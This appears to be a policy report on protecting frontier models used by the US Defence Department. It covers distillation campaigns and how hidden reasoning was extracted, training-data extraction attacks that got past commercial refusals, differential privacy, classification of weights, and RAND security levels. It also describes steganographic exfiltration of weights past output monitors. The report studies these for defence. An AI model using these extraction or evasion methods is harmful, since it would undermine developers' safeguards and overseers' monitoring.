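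Independent researchers had found a similar weakness. Their August 2026 paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes feeding a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they tested the attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and could no longer repeat it after the companies acknowledged their report. A competitor could train on the recovered text immediately, whereas the small part of the weights that Carlini's team had recovered earlier has few immediate uses.

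Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If that's right, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were getting answers from Claude. In July, Moonshot had denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he couldn't yet judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. In October, Anthropic also accused Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

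### How much of rivals' progress it explains

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and the four companies that Anthropic had accused or would soon accuse. They said these six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

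Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies might have meant later versions of R1 and V3, though the dates would still be wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight. These errors don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason to check the rest of the advisory.

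The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone is weak evidence. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would total 300 million tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. Even several billion tokens could hardly have supplied most of these models' knowledge. But 150,000 exchanges is about 14 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used, and that many could well improve particular skills, such as reasoning or coding, that developers add late in training and that customers value most.

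A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as The Straits Times reports. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* stresses talent, efficient methods and access to American hardware, and puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. That lag doesn't show whether distillation is the main factor, because a company that depended on it would always trail the developer whose model it distilled, but so would an independent company with less computing power.

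An article in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". But even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. Almost all of that record comes from companies that say they are victims of distillation, or from officials who have not published their intelligence.

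OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training two versions of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what an ordinary customer sees, including a summary of the reasoning. This is a narrower test than a controlled experiment that trains the same student once with the teacher's answers and once without.

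After the first round of training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. After a further round, it did better only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other version did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That is a fair reading, but the advantage looks small given how much effort companies put into hiding the reasoning. Because both versions learned from the teacher model, the experiment can't show how much either gained from distillation as a whole.

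Distillation probably gave several Chinese companies a real shortcut to particular skills, but nobody outside those companies seems able to say how large it was. The size matters for policy because blocking distillation would slow these companies greatly if it is the core of their work. If it's a supplement, even a perfect defence would leave American developers with strong competitors.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

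Limiting the number of requests per account does very little against a large network, which can spread its requests across many accounts. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account. On OpenAI's two busiest days, users averaged about four requests each. No developer could set a limit that low without driving away its customers.

Developers can instead make accounts harder to open. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters used these most often. Students, researchers and small companies therefore have to prove who they are and may wait longer for access.

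Hiding the reasoning text also prevents customers, who see only a summary, from fully checking how the model reached its answer. In recent Claude models, Anthropic has restricted how reasoning moves between accounts and stopped older, less protected models from processing text that newer ones produced. Some developers had to rewrite their software as a result, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

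OpenAI tested its own protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who once needed about two tries would now need about 500. A network with thousands of accounts could make that many, but each failure gives OpenAI another chance to detect the attack. Real attackers may also use methods that the automated ones didn't.

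Other defences detect suspicious requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones, and reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Extraction attempts may be rarer than that, so most flagged requests could be honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning. Out of a million requests, a classifier that caught every attempt would flag 100 extraction attempts and up to 1,000 honest requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but customers may also be charged for honest requests that are wrongly blocked.

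A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers. Google says its defences can degrade the performance of a student model, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend "subtly" altering responses. This has an advantage over refusing to answer, because an attacker who is refused knows to change accounts, while one who gets slightly bad data may train on it. But it is the most troubling defence for honest users, because a customer mistaken for a distiller gets a wrong answer with no warning and could act on it. Nobody should use this method on a service that gives soldiers maintenance or medical advice.

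Each company sees only its own traffic, so a network that spreads its requests over several developers and cloud providers may look harmless to each of them. Sharing account names, payment details and prompt patterns would expose more of these networks, but it would also give competitors information about innocent customers. Companies also worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting the exchange.

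Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The estimate covers only reasoning text extracted from Claude. It leaves out ordinary answers, which are still good training material, and whatever the same companies now take from other developers. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, giving up the revenue from it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

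A model may have weaker protection on another company's computers than on its developer's own service. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's next step is to ensure that such installations have the same protections as its own service. This matters to the Defence Department, which can receive a developer's model through a cloud company.

### The response in Washington

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, so a company that uses it this way without permission breaks a contract. Using false identities may break other laws, but American courts have little power over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

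On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum on the subject. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns that let them release models that seem comparable at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. In June, NSPM-11 also called for protecting frontier models from distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt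 AI faster* notes.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House in April, would go further. The government would have 180 days to identify the companies behind extraction attacks and the networks that supply their accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The president could also freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

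Just Security defends that discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives him something to bargain with. It also values the reports the bill would require, because they might show how much each company depends on distillation. The Law Reform Institute, its author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share narrow security information. The two agencies issued a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2014. In the US, cloud companies would bear the burden of screening their customers, and American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models might end up dealing with a sanctioned company.

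Others doubt that Washington's plan will change much. Lawfare called the April memo "governmental fist-shaking". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai thinks the campaign reflects a deeper American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. At meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

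### Licences, open weights and second-hand answers

Most leading developers legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones to offer a cheaper product, and Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. Unauthorised distillation uses the same training and only lacks the owner's permission, so a developer often can't tell the two apart from a few prompts. If the Navy wanted a small model that could run on a ship without a connection to shore, a licence to distil a larger one might be the best way to get it. The licence would need to settle who owns the smaller model and who may copy it. The smaller model's weights would also need protection, because they would contain some of the larger model's most valuable skills.

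Distilling an open-weight model exposes nothing secret, but it might breach the licence if the developer set conditions on what others may build. The problem is harder when the open-weight model was itself distilled from another model without permission. Suppose one company distils Claude against Anthropic's terms and publishes the result, and a second company then distils that. The second company gains some of Claude's skills without ever opening an account with Anthropic or agreeing to its terms. By then, banning accounts is useless, and sanctioning the first company doesn't withdraw the model it published.

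A company can also train a model on answers that other people requested. Chatbot conversations are all over the internet, and a developer that trains on web pages will absorb some of them unintentionally. A model that occasionally calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence of a campaign. Buying conversations in bulk from the operator of another app is more deliberate. Martindale describes this as still hard to stop, because the requests are ordinary questions from real users and nothing marks them as suspicious. It's best to count this as distillation, since the student model learns the same things. Whether it is also a breach depends on what the app's operator agreed to.

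Government users sent GenAI.mil more prompts in its first five months than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three companies of collecting. If the operator keeps the answers with the prompts, an intruder who copied the logs would also get a large set of training examples for a rival model.

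## Recovering sensitive data from a trained model

A model trained on a log of prompts can reproduce some of the original text when given the right prompt. Getting the text from the model is harder than reading a copy of the log, because the model's weights are only numbers and nobody can read a document by looking at them.

Sensitive data can be recovered from a trained model because training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in its training text. A model can learn grammar from patterns across millions of sentences, but a phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them very high probability.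 Extraction is getting the model to write those sequences out.

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99 per cent, it will produce all 50 about 61 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts. But someone who tries 200 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting the passage at least once.

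Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and compares how well the model predicts it with how well the model predicts similar text from outside the training set. The result is only a yes or a no, but it can be valuable. For example, a foreign intelligence service that has bought a possibly forged naval report could use the Navy's model to check whether the report is genuine.

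Inversion recovers features of the training data but not exact records. For example, a face-recognition model can yield a blurred likeness of someone it was trained to recognise. A foreign navy could ask the US Navy's maintenance model how long repairs usually take on each class of ship, and work out which class breaks down most. The model could reveal this even if it had not memorised any reports.

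### What researchers have extracted

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated many passages with the model and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, for example because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than a smaller model did. OpenAI helped to check these against the training data, which confirmed that 604 were memorised. They included the contact details of 16 private individuals, and usernames from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

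Small changes to a prompt greatly affected how much memorized text GPT-2 reproduced. When Carlini and colleagues gave it the prompt "3.14159", it continued with 25 correct digits of pi, but "pi is 3.14159" produced 799. A model may therefore have memorized text that one prompt fails to extract.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguished between two measures of memorisation. Text is "discoverable" if a model completes it when a tester supplies the true opening from the training set, and "extractable" if an adversary can get it without access to that set. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorise about 1 per cent of their training data, while actual attacks had recovered far less. The researchers automatically checked the output of open models against the training data and showed that the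 attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify.

Under ordinary prompts, only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output matched passages of 50 tokens or more in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made the model abandon its chat style and produce training text about 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal details. OpenAI's training had made the model behave like an assistant but had not removed what it had memorised. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

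Later models still leaked. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
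|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 per cent of a book or less in most of their other experiments. They mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily, and they used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models. All four models are now more than a year old. The experiment shows that refusals and filters on a commercial service can fail to protect memorised text. It is much weaker evidence about secrets, because the web is full of copies and quotations of Harry Potter, while a classified report may exist in only one database.

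### Repetition, size and small training sets

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) describes the published experiment closest to the Navy's situation. The researchers fine-tuned four small models, each with about one to two billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the data, each appearing between one and 50 times. Then they gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

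Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 16.4 per cent of the details that appeared five times in its training data, 64.4 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 per cent of those that appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma-2-2B leaked 46.9 per cent of those that appeared five times. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing up to ten appearances but 61.7 per cent at 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at different frequencies. It leaked none of them after one appearance, 36 per cent after five and 98 per cent after 50.

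A secret mentioned once in a large training set is therefore fairly safe from this kind of attack, though Carlini recovered chat usernames that appeared in only one document. The most important facts in maintenance records, however, are likely to recur. If a destroyer has a gearbox fault that nobody can fix, engineers will mention it in report after report. Removing duplicate documents won't help much, because the reports differ even when they describe the same fault.

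Extraction was easier in this test than it might be elsewhere, because Noor and colleagues had trained the models to pick out personal details from text and the attacker knew the exact words before each detail. But an attacker may be able to guess the opening of a military report easily, since many follow a standard format.

Larger models generally memorise more. Nasr's team generated a billion tokens from each of two LLaMA models and found nearly five times as many distinct memorised passages from the 65-billion-parameter model as from the seven-billion-parameter one. They also found that models trained for longer leak more. The departments would presumably fine-tune models far larger than Noor's, so they shouldn't assume that a secret is safe if it appears fewer than ten times.

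Fine-tuning adds a risk because the training set is usually small and valuable. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out that the difference between the original and fine-tuned models is a strong clue to what was in the set. Anyone can make that comparison if the Navy started from an open-weight model. The paper also describes a defence called Goldfish Loss, which ignores randomly chosen tokens during training so the model never learns a complete passage. This reduces exact copying but gives no mathematical guarantee.

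### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Imagine two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training involves randomness, so each set could produce many possible models. A training method is differentially private if, for every set of possible models S,

P(the result is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(the result is in S, without it) + δ,

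and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the first limit fails.

When delta is zero, differential privacy limits membership inference. If an adversary starts out thinking there is an even chance that a report was in the training set, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, which raises the adversary's estimate of the probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

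| Epsilon | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection against an adversary who already puts the chance at 50 per cent. It guarantees more against one who starts with a much lower estimate. If the adversary starts at one in 1,000, an epsilon of 8 lets their estimate rise to about 75 per cent, while an epsilon of 1 keeps it below 0.3 per cent. These are upper limits for any attack, and real attacks may be much less successful.

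The usual way to train like this adds two steps to each round of ordinary training. The program works out how each example would change the weights and shrinks, or "clips", any change above a fixed size, so that no single example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined change to hide each example's remaining effect.

Clipping alone is not enough to prevent leaks. In Noor's experiment, it delayed them in LLaMA, which leaked most of the details only when they appeared 50 times in the training data. But at 50 appearances, Gemma-3 leaked more with clipping than without it, 83.3 per cent against 61.7. When the researchers also added noise, at an epsilon of 5, they recovered nothing in 9,600 tests across the four models. Ten further attempts at each detail, with random variation in the model's answers, also failed.

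### Records and facts

The guarantee protects a single record, but a fact can appear in many. If a fault appears in 20 reports, removing one of them hardly changes what the model learns about it. To hide the fault, the guarantee has to cover all 20 reports at once, which multiplies epsilon by 20. An epsilon of 1 per report becomes 20 for the fault, which allows an adversary's odds to rise by a factor of about 485 million. To give the fault an epsilon of 1, the Navy would need to train with an epsilon of 0.05 per report, which takes much more noise.

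In Noor's study, a phone number that appeared 50 times in training at an epsilon of 5 had a combined epsilon of 250, so the mathematical guarantee gave it no useful protection. The attacks the researchers tried did not extract it, which is encouraging, but a better attack could succeed without breaking the guarantee. Noor and colleagues similarly warn against treating zero extractions as proof.

The Navy could instead count everything about one ship as a single record. Carlini's team thought such grouping impractical for web pages because nobody labels which pages concern which person. Naval reports at least name the ship, but the training program would have to limit the combined effect of perhaps thousands of reports about each ship, and a navy has too few destroyers for the noise to average out.

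Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn general patterns while hiding individuals, so that a hospital can study a disease without exposing its patients. Even if it protected each ship perfectly, it would not hide a weakness that all of them share. If every destroyer has the same unreliable pump, that is a general pattern, and a foreign navy would want to know about it.

### What private training costs

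Noor's experiment also measured how well the models did two ordinary tasks after fine-tuning. In one they sorted news stories into four topics, and in the other they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Private training at an epsilon of 5 made all four models worse at both:

| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, private training | Sentence logic, ordinary training | Sentence logic, private training |
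|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence-logic task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4 per cent is no better than guessing. Google also trained VaultGemma from scratch with differential privacy, and even after ordinary fine-tuning it scores about 20 points below the similar-sized Gemma-3 on that task. The two models may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that differential privacy lowers accuracy when used in the original training run too.

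These losses may be larger than necessary. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for ordinary and private training, which makes the comparison fair, but a team that tuned them for private training could probably do better. Larger models may also lose less, since the largest of the four lost the least, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

The noise also tends to reduce accuracy most on rare cases, because it hides whatever appears in only a few examples. A maintenance assistant could then know the common faults but not the unusual ones, which engineers most need help with.

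Training a model normally and then checking it for leaks would be cheaper, but the checks are unreliable. In a broader test by Noor's team, a membership test called Window-Based Comparison was very good at telling training records from other records, but its scores barely helped predict which details a model would reveal. When the researchers compared a detail that the model revealed with one that it didn't, the revealed detail scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. A department therefore has to try extracting data from the model directly, which can still miss leaks.

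### The Defence Department's plans

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Defence Department was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would use a copy of the model inside an accredited data centre, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to first test the idea on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

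Models already answered questions about classified documents on the Defence Department's networks without being trained on them. Training on such documents would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* relays experts' warnings that staff could then discover soldiers' names or other details they aren't cleared to see. It describes a leak to the internet or the AI companies as unlikely because the systems have no internet connection. That assessment is reasonable for casual leaks, but it doesn't account for someone stealing the weights.

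The models in use by September 2026 may be different. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early use of "military-tuned frontier AI models". "Tuned" could mean fine-tuned on military documents, or it could mean that a company changed the model's standing instructions or its rules on what to refuse.

One of these products is ChatGPT Mil, which joined GenAI.mil in August along with xAI's Grok. The department calls it "tailored to warfighter needs" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). GenAI.mil is only for unclassified work, so a model fine-tuned on classified reports would not belong there. The tuned models therefore don't show that the March plan has gone ahead.

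### Training on secrets or looking them up

The alternative to training is retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, a program searches a library of documents, copies the relevant passages into the prompt and has the model answer from them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems that give each analyst a library of only the documents they are allowed to see, and often delete the questions and answers when a session ends.

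Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German an example of how training a model can break the need-to-know rule. An analyst who works on Iraq has no need to read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. If the agency trained a single assistant on everything, she could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia, and "compartmentalization goes out the window", Raymond said. He now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he profits if agencies choose those systems, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

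The agency could train the model to refuse such questions, but the ChatGPT and book experiments show how refusals can fail. It could also train a separate model for each compartment, but an analyst cleared for three compartments needs a model that can connect all three, and with ten compartments there are 1,023 possible combinations of access.

Retrieval also makes mistakes easier to correct. If someone puts a report in the wrong library, an administrator can remove it, and the next answer won't use it. If the report was in a training set, the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without it.

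However, a model trained on repair reports can learn patterns that a search may miss. A search finds a few passages that resemble the question, but an engineer's question about a vibration may depend on a faint pattern across thousands of repairs. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as "kind of a Catch-22", because an assistant with too little information can't do its job. But an ordinary database can find many such patterns and also check permissions, so the Navy should try that before training a model on the reports.

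Retrieval can still expose sensitive data. A badly configured assistant might search with its own broad permissions instead of the analyst's, or store copies of documents in an index that is less carefully protected than the originals. Even with correct permissions, an assistant can combine ten documents that an analyst is allowed to read into a conclusion that she isn't allowed to see. A determined analyst could do this by hand, but an assistant does it in seconds and for every user. Retrieval is still the better default for classified material because administrators can find and fix its failures.

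### When weights become secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out the basic US rules on classification. Only designated officials can make the original decision to classify information. Derivative classification, in which new material keeps its source's marking, is much more common. The order applies it to anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, but doesn't mention model weights.

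Weights trained on Secret reports seem to count as "a new form" of the information in those reports. A compressed Secret report is still classified even though nobody can read the compressed file directly, so weights aren't exempt just because they are a file of numbers. A stronger objection is that a model keeps only some of its training text, so a particular set of weights might contain no secrets. This is hard to prove, because a better prompt might succeed where earlier extraction attempts failed. A cautious default of treating such weights as classified will therefore sometimes protect weights that hold nothing sensitive.

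Copyright lawyers are having a similar argument. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, now under appeal, that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, even before anyone extracts it. The ruling does not apply to American secrets, but it shows that at least one court has treated weights as containing the text.

Unclassified records can create the same problem. Under the order's compilation rule, unclassified items can be classified as a collection if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy and that none of them reveals alone. A single fuel order reveals little, but a model trained on every fuel order for five years might predict where the fleet is going. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a related worry from Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security,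 a Washington think tank, that an adversary could work out sensitive information from fragments that officials had declassified separately.

That article describes a pilot of an Air Force AI system that could eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. The department has hundreds of officials who make these decisions and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Software might help spot risky combinations that a busy official would miss. But a system that has processed enough material to recognise them would itself need strong protection, especially if the department trains it on that material.

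### Add-on weights, distilled models and stored prompts

The small companion files that some fine-tuning produces can memorise sensitive data. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin tables of numbers to adjust each large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, which has nearly 17 million numbers, the two thin tables typically have about 131,000 between them, or less than 1 per cent. Noor's team fine-tuned all four models this way, so a companion file of this kind was enough to memorise hundreds of phone numbers and email addresses.

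An add-on trained on Secret reports should therefore be classified Secret. The original model outside the facility doesn't change, so the developer can go on selling it. This makes add-ons a useful way to keep the government's data apart from the developer's product. An agency could also train one add-on for each compartment and load only those that a user is cleared for. This would help enforce need-to-know, but administrators would have to prevent users from loading the wrong add-ons, and combining several might produce worse answers.

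Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, is harder to judge. Suppose the Navy uses its Secret model to write 50,000 answers about general ship repair, has cleared staff remove anything sensitive, and trains a small unclassified model on the rest. The staff can catch a ship's name or a date, but they will find it much harder to notice that the answers recommend carrying spare pumps more often than any public manual does, which would reveal how often the pumps fail. If the Navy trained the teacher with differential privacy, the same limit on what the training reports can reveal applies to the student, provided that nobody uses those reports again, because later processing can't weaken the guarantee. Without that protection, the student should keep the teacher's classification until an official with the proper authority decides otherwise.

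Stored prompts don't alter the model's weights, so deleting every copy of them removes the secret completely, but finding every copy is difficult. ChatGPT Mil has files, projects and custom assistants as well as chats, so documents can stay in the system long after a conversation ends. If an employee attaches a sensitive file to a custom assistant and shares the assistant with colleagues, those colleagues may be able to ask it about a file they couldn't open themselves. Deleting prompts quickly also makes misuse harder to detect, because a security team would need the logs to notice a cleared employee spending an evening asking about a compartment they don't have access to.

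The department could keep the logs for a fixed period, classify them at the level of their most sensitive text, and forbid training on them. Even if every prompt were unclassified, a model trained on all of them might be secret under the rule on compilation.

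## Security practices that keep weights from a hostile state

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to help developers plan their defences. Each level is meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of what it adds | Independent layers |
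|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records, standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of every copy, reviews by outsiders | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
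| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on who may supply hardware and software | 8 |

An attacker has to defeat each independent layer of security separately. An attacker with a 50% chance of defeating each of eight such layers would get through all of them about once in 256 attempts. But if one administrator's password opens three of the layers, those three provide only one layer of protection.

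RAND describes a system at any of the first four security levels (SL1 to SL4) as "likely" to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

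In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published draft requirements for the top security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

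Under the draft, a developer keeps its most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. The computers that load the weights are in smaller areas of that network called Weight Enclaves. Most researchers work outside the enclaves and send requests to the model, so an intruder on one of their computers can't open the weights file.

This design suits a developer that uses a model mainly for its own research, which is the case the draft addresses. It doesn't suit a public chatbot, because the network can't have publicly accessible parts. It's unclear whether a company could sell access to a model under SL5 protection, and RAND thought this would need more research.

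### Limits on outgoing data

A one-terabyte weights file contains 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out of a building would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Thiergart and colleagues would therefore fit each enclave with hardware that can't send data out faster than a set rate. An attacker who controls the computers inside can't raise this limit by changing their software, and the limit holds even if nobody notices the attack. The draft doesn't specify the rate, because the right figure depends on the size of the model and how long the developer thinks it would take to detect and stop a theft.

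A thief could shorten the 93 days to about 23 by compressing the file to a quarter of its size. Models often still work fairly well after their weights are rounded from two bytes each to half a byte.

A limit on how fast data can leave the servers helps only if the weights are much larger than the data that must legitimately leave. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so sending 50 tokens a second to each of a thousand people requires 1.6 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take 58 days to leave. A public service that sends a million tokens a second requires 32 megabits a second, and the same file could leave in less than three days.

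The Defence Department's needs may be closer to the smaller case. If users of GenAI.mil, its site for unclassified work, received 50 million answers of 500 tokens each in the first five months, the text would total about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the file. Even with a limit set at ten times the average rate, to allow for busy hours, copying out the weights would take about five months. This margin will shrink if the department relies more on agents, which can write code for hours at a time.

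Developers can reduce the data that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from each answer, which also keeps that reasoning from anyone trying to distil the model. They also suggest putting systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.

A developer also needs to check the content of outgoing data, because a limit on volume doesn't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights. Raw weights look like random characters, so a simple program could block them. The thief would then have to hide the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. For example, a choice between two synonyms could stand for a 0 or a 1. If each token carried one hidden bit, the thief would need to send 32 bits of text for every bit of the weights, and the 93 days would become about eight years. Output checking can therefore slow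 a theft even if it never detects the hidden message. The draft calls for monitoring for steganography, but gives no evidence of how well any method works.

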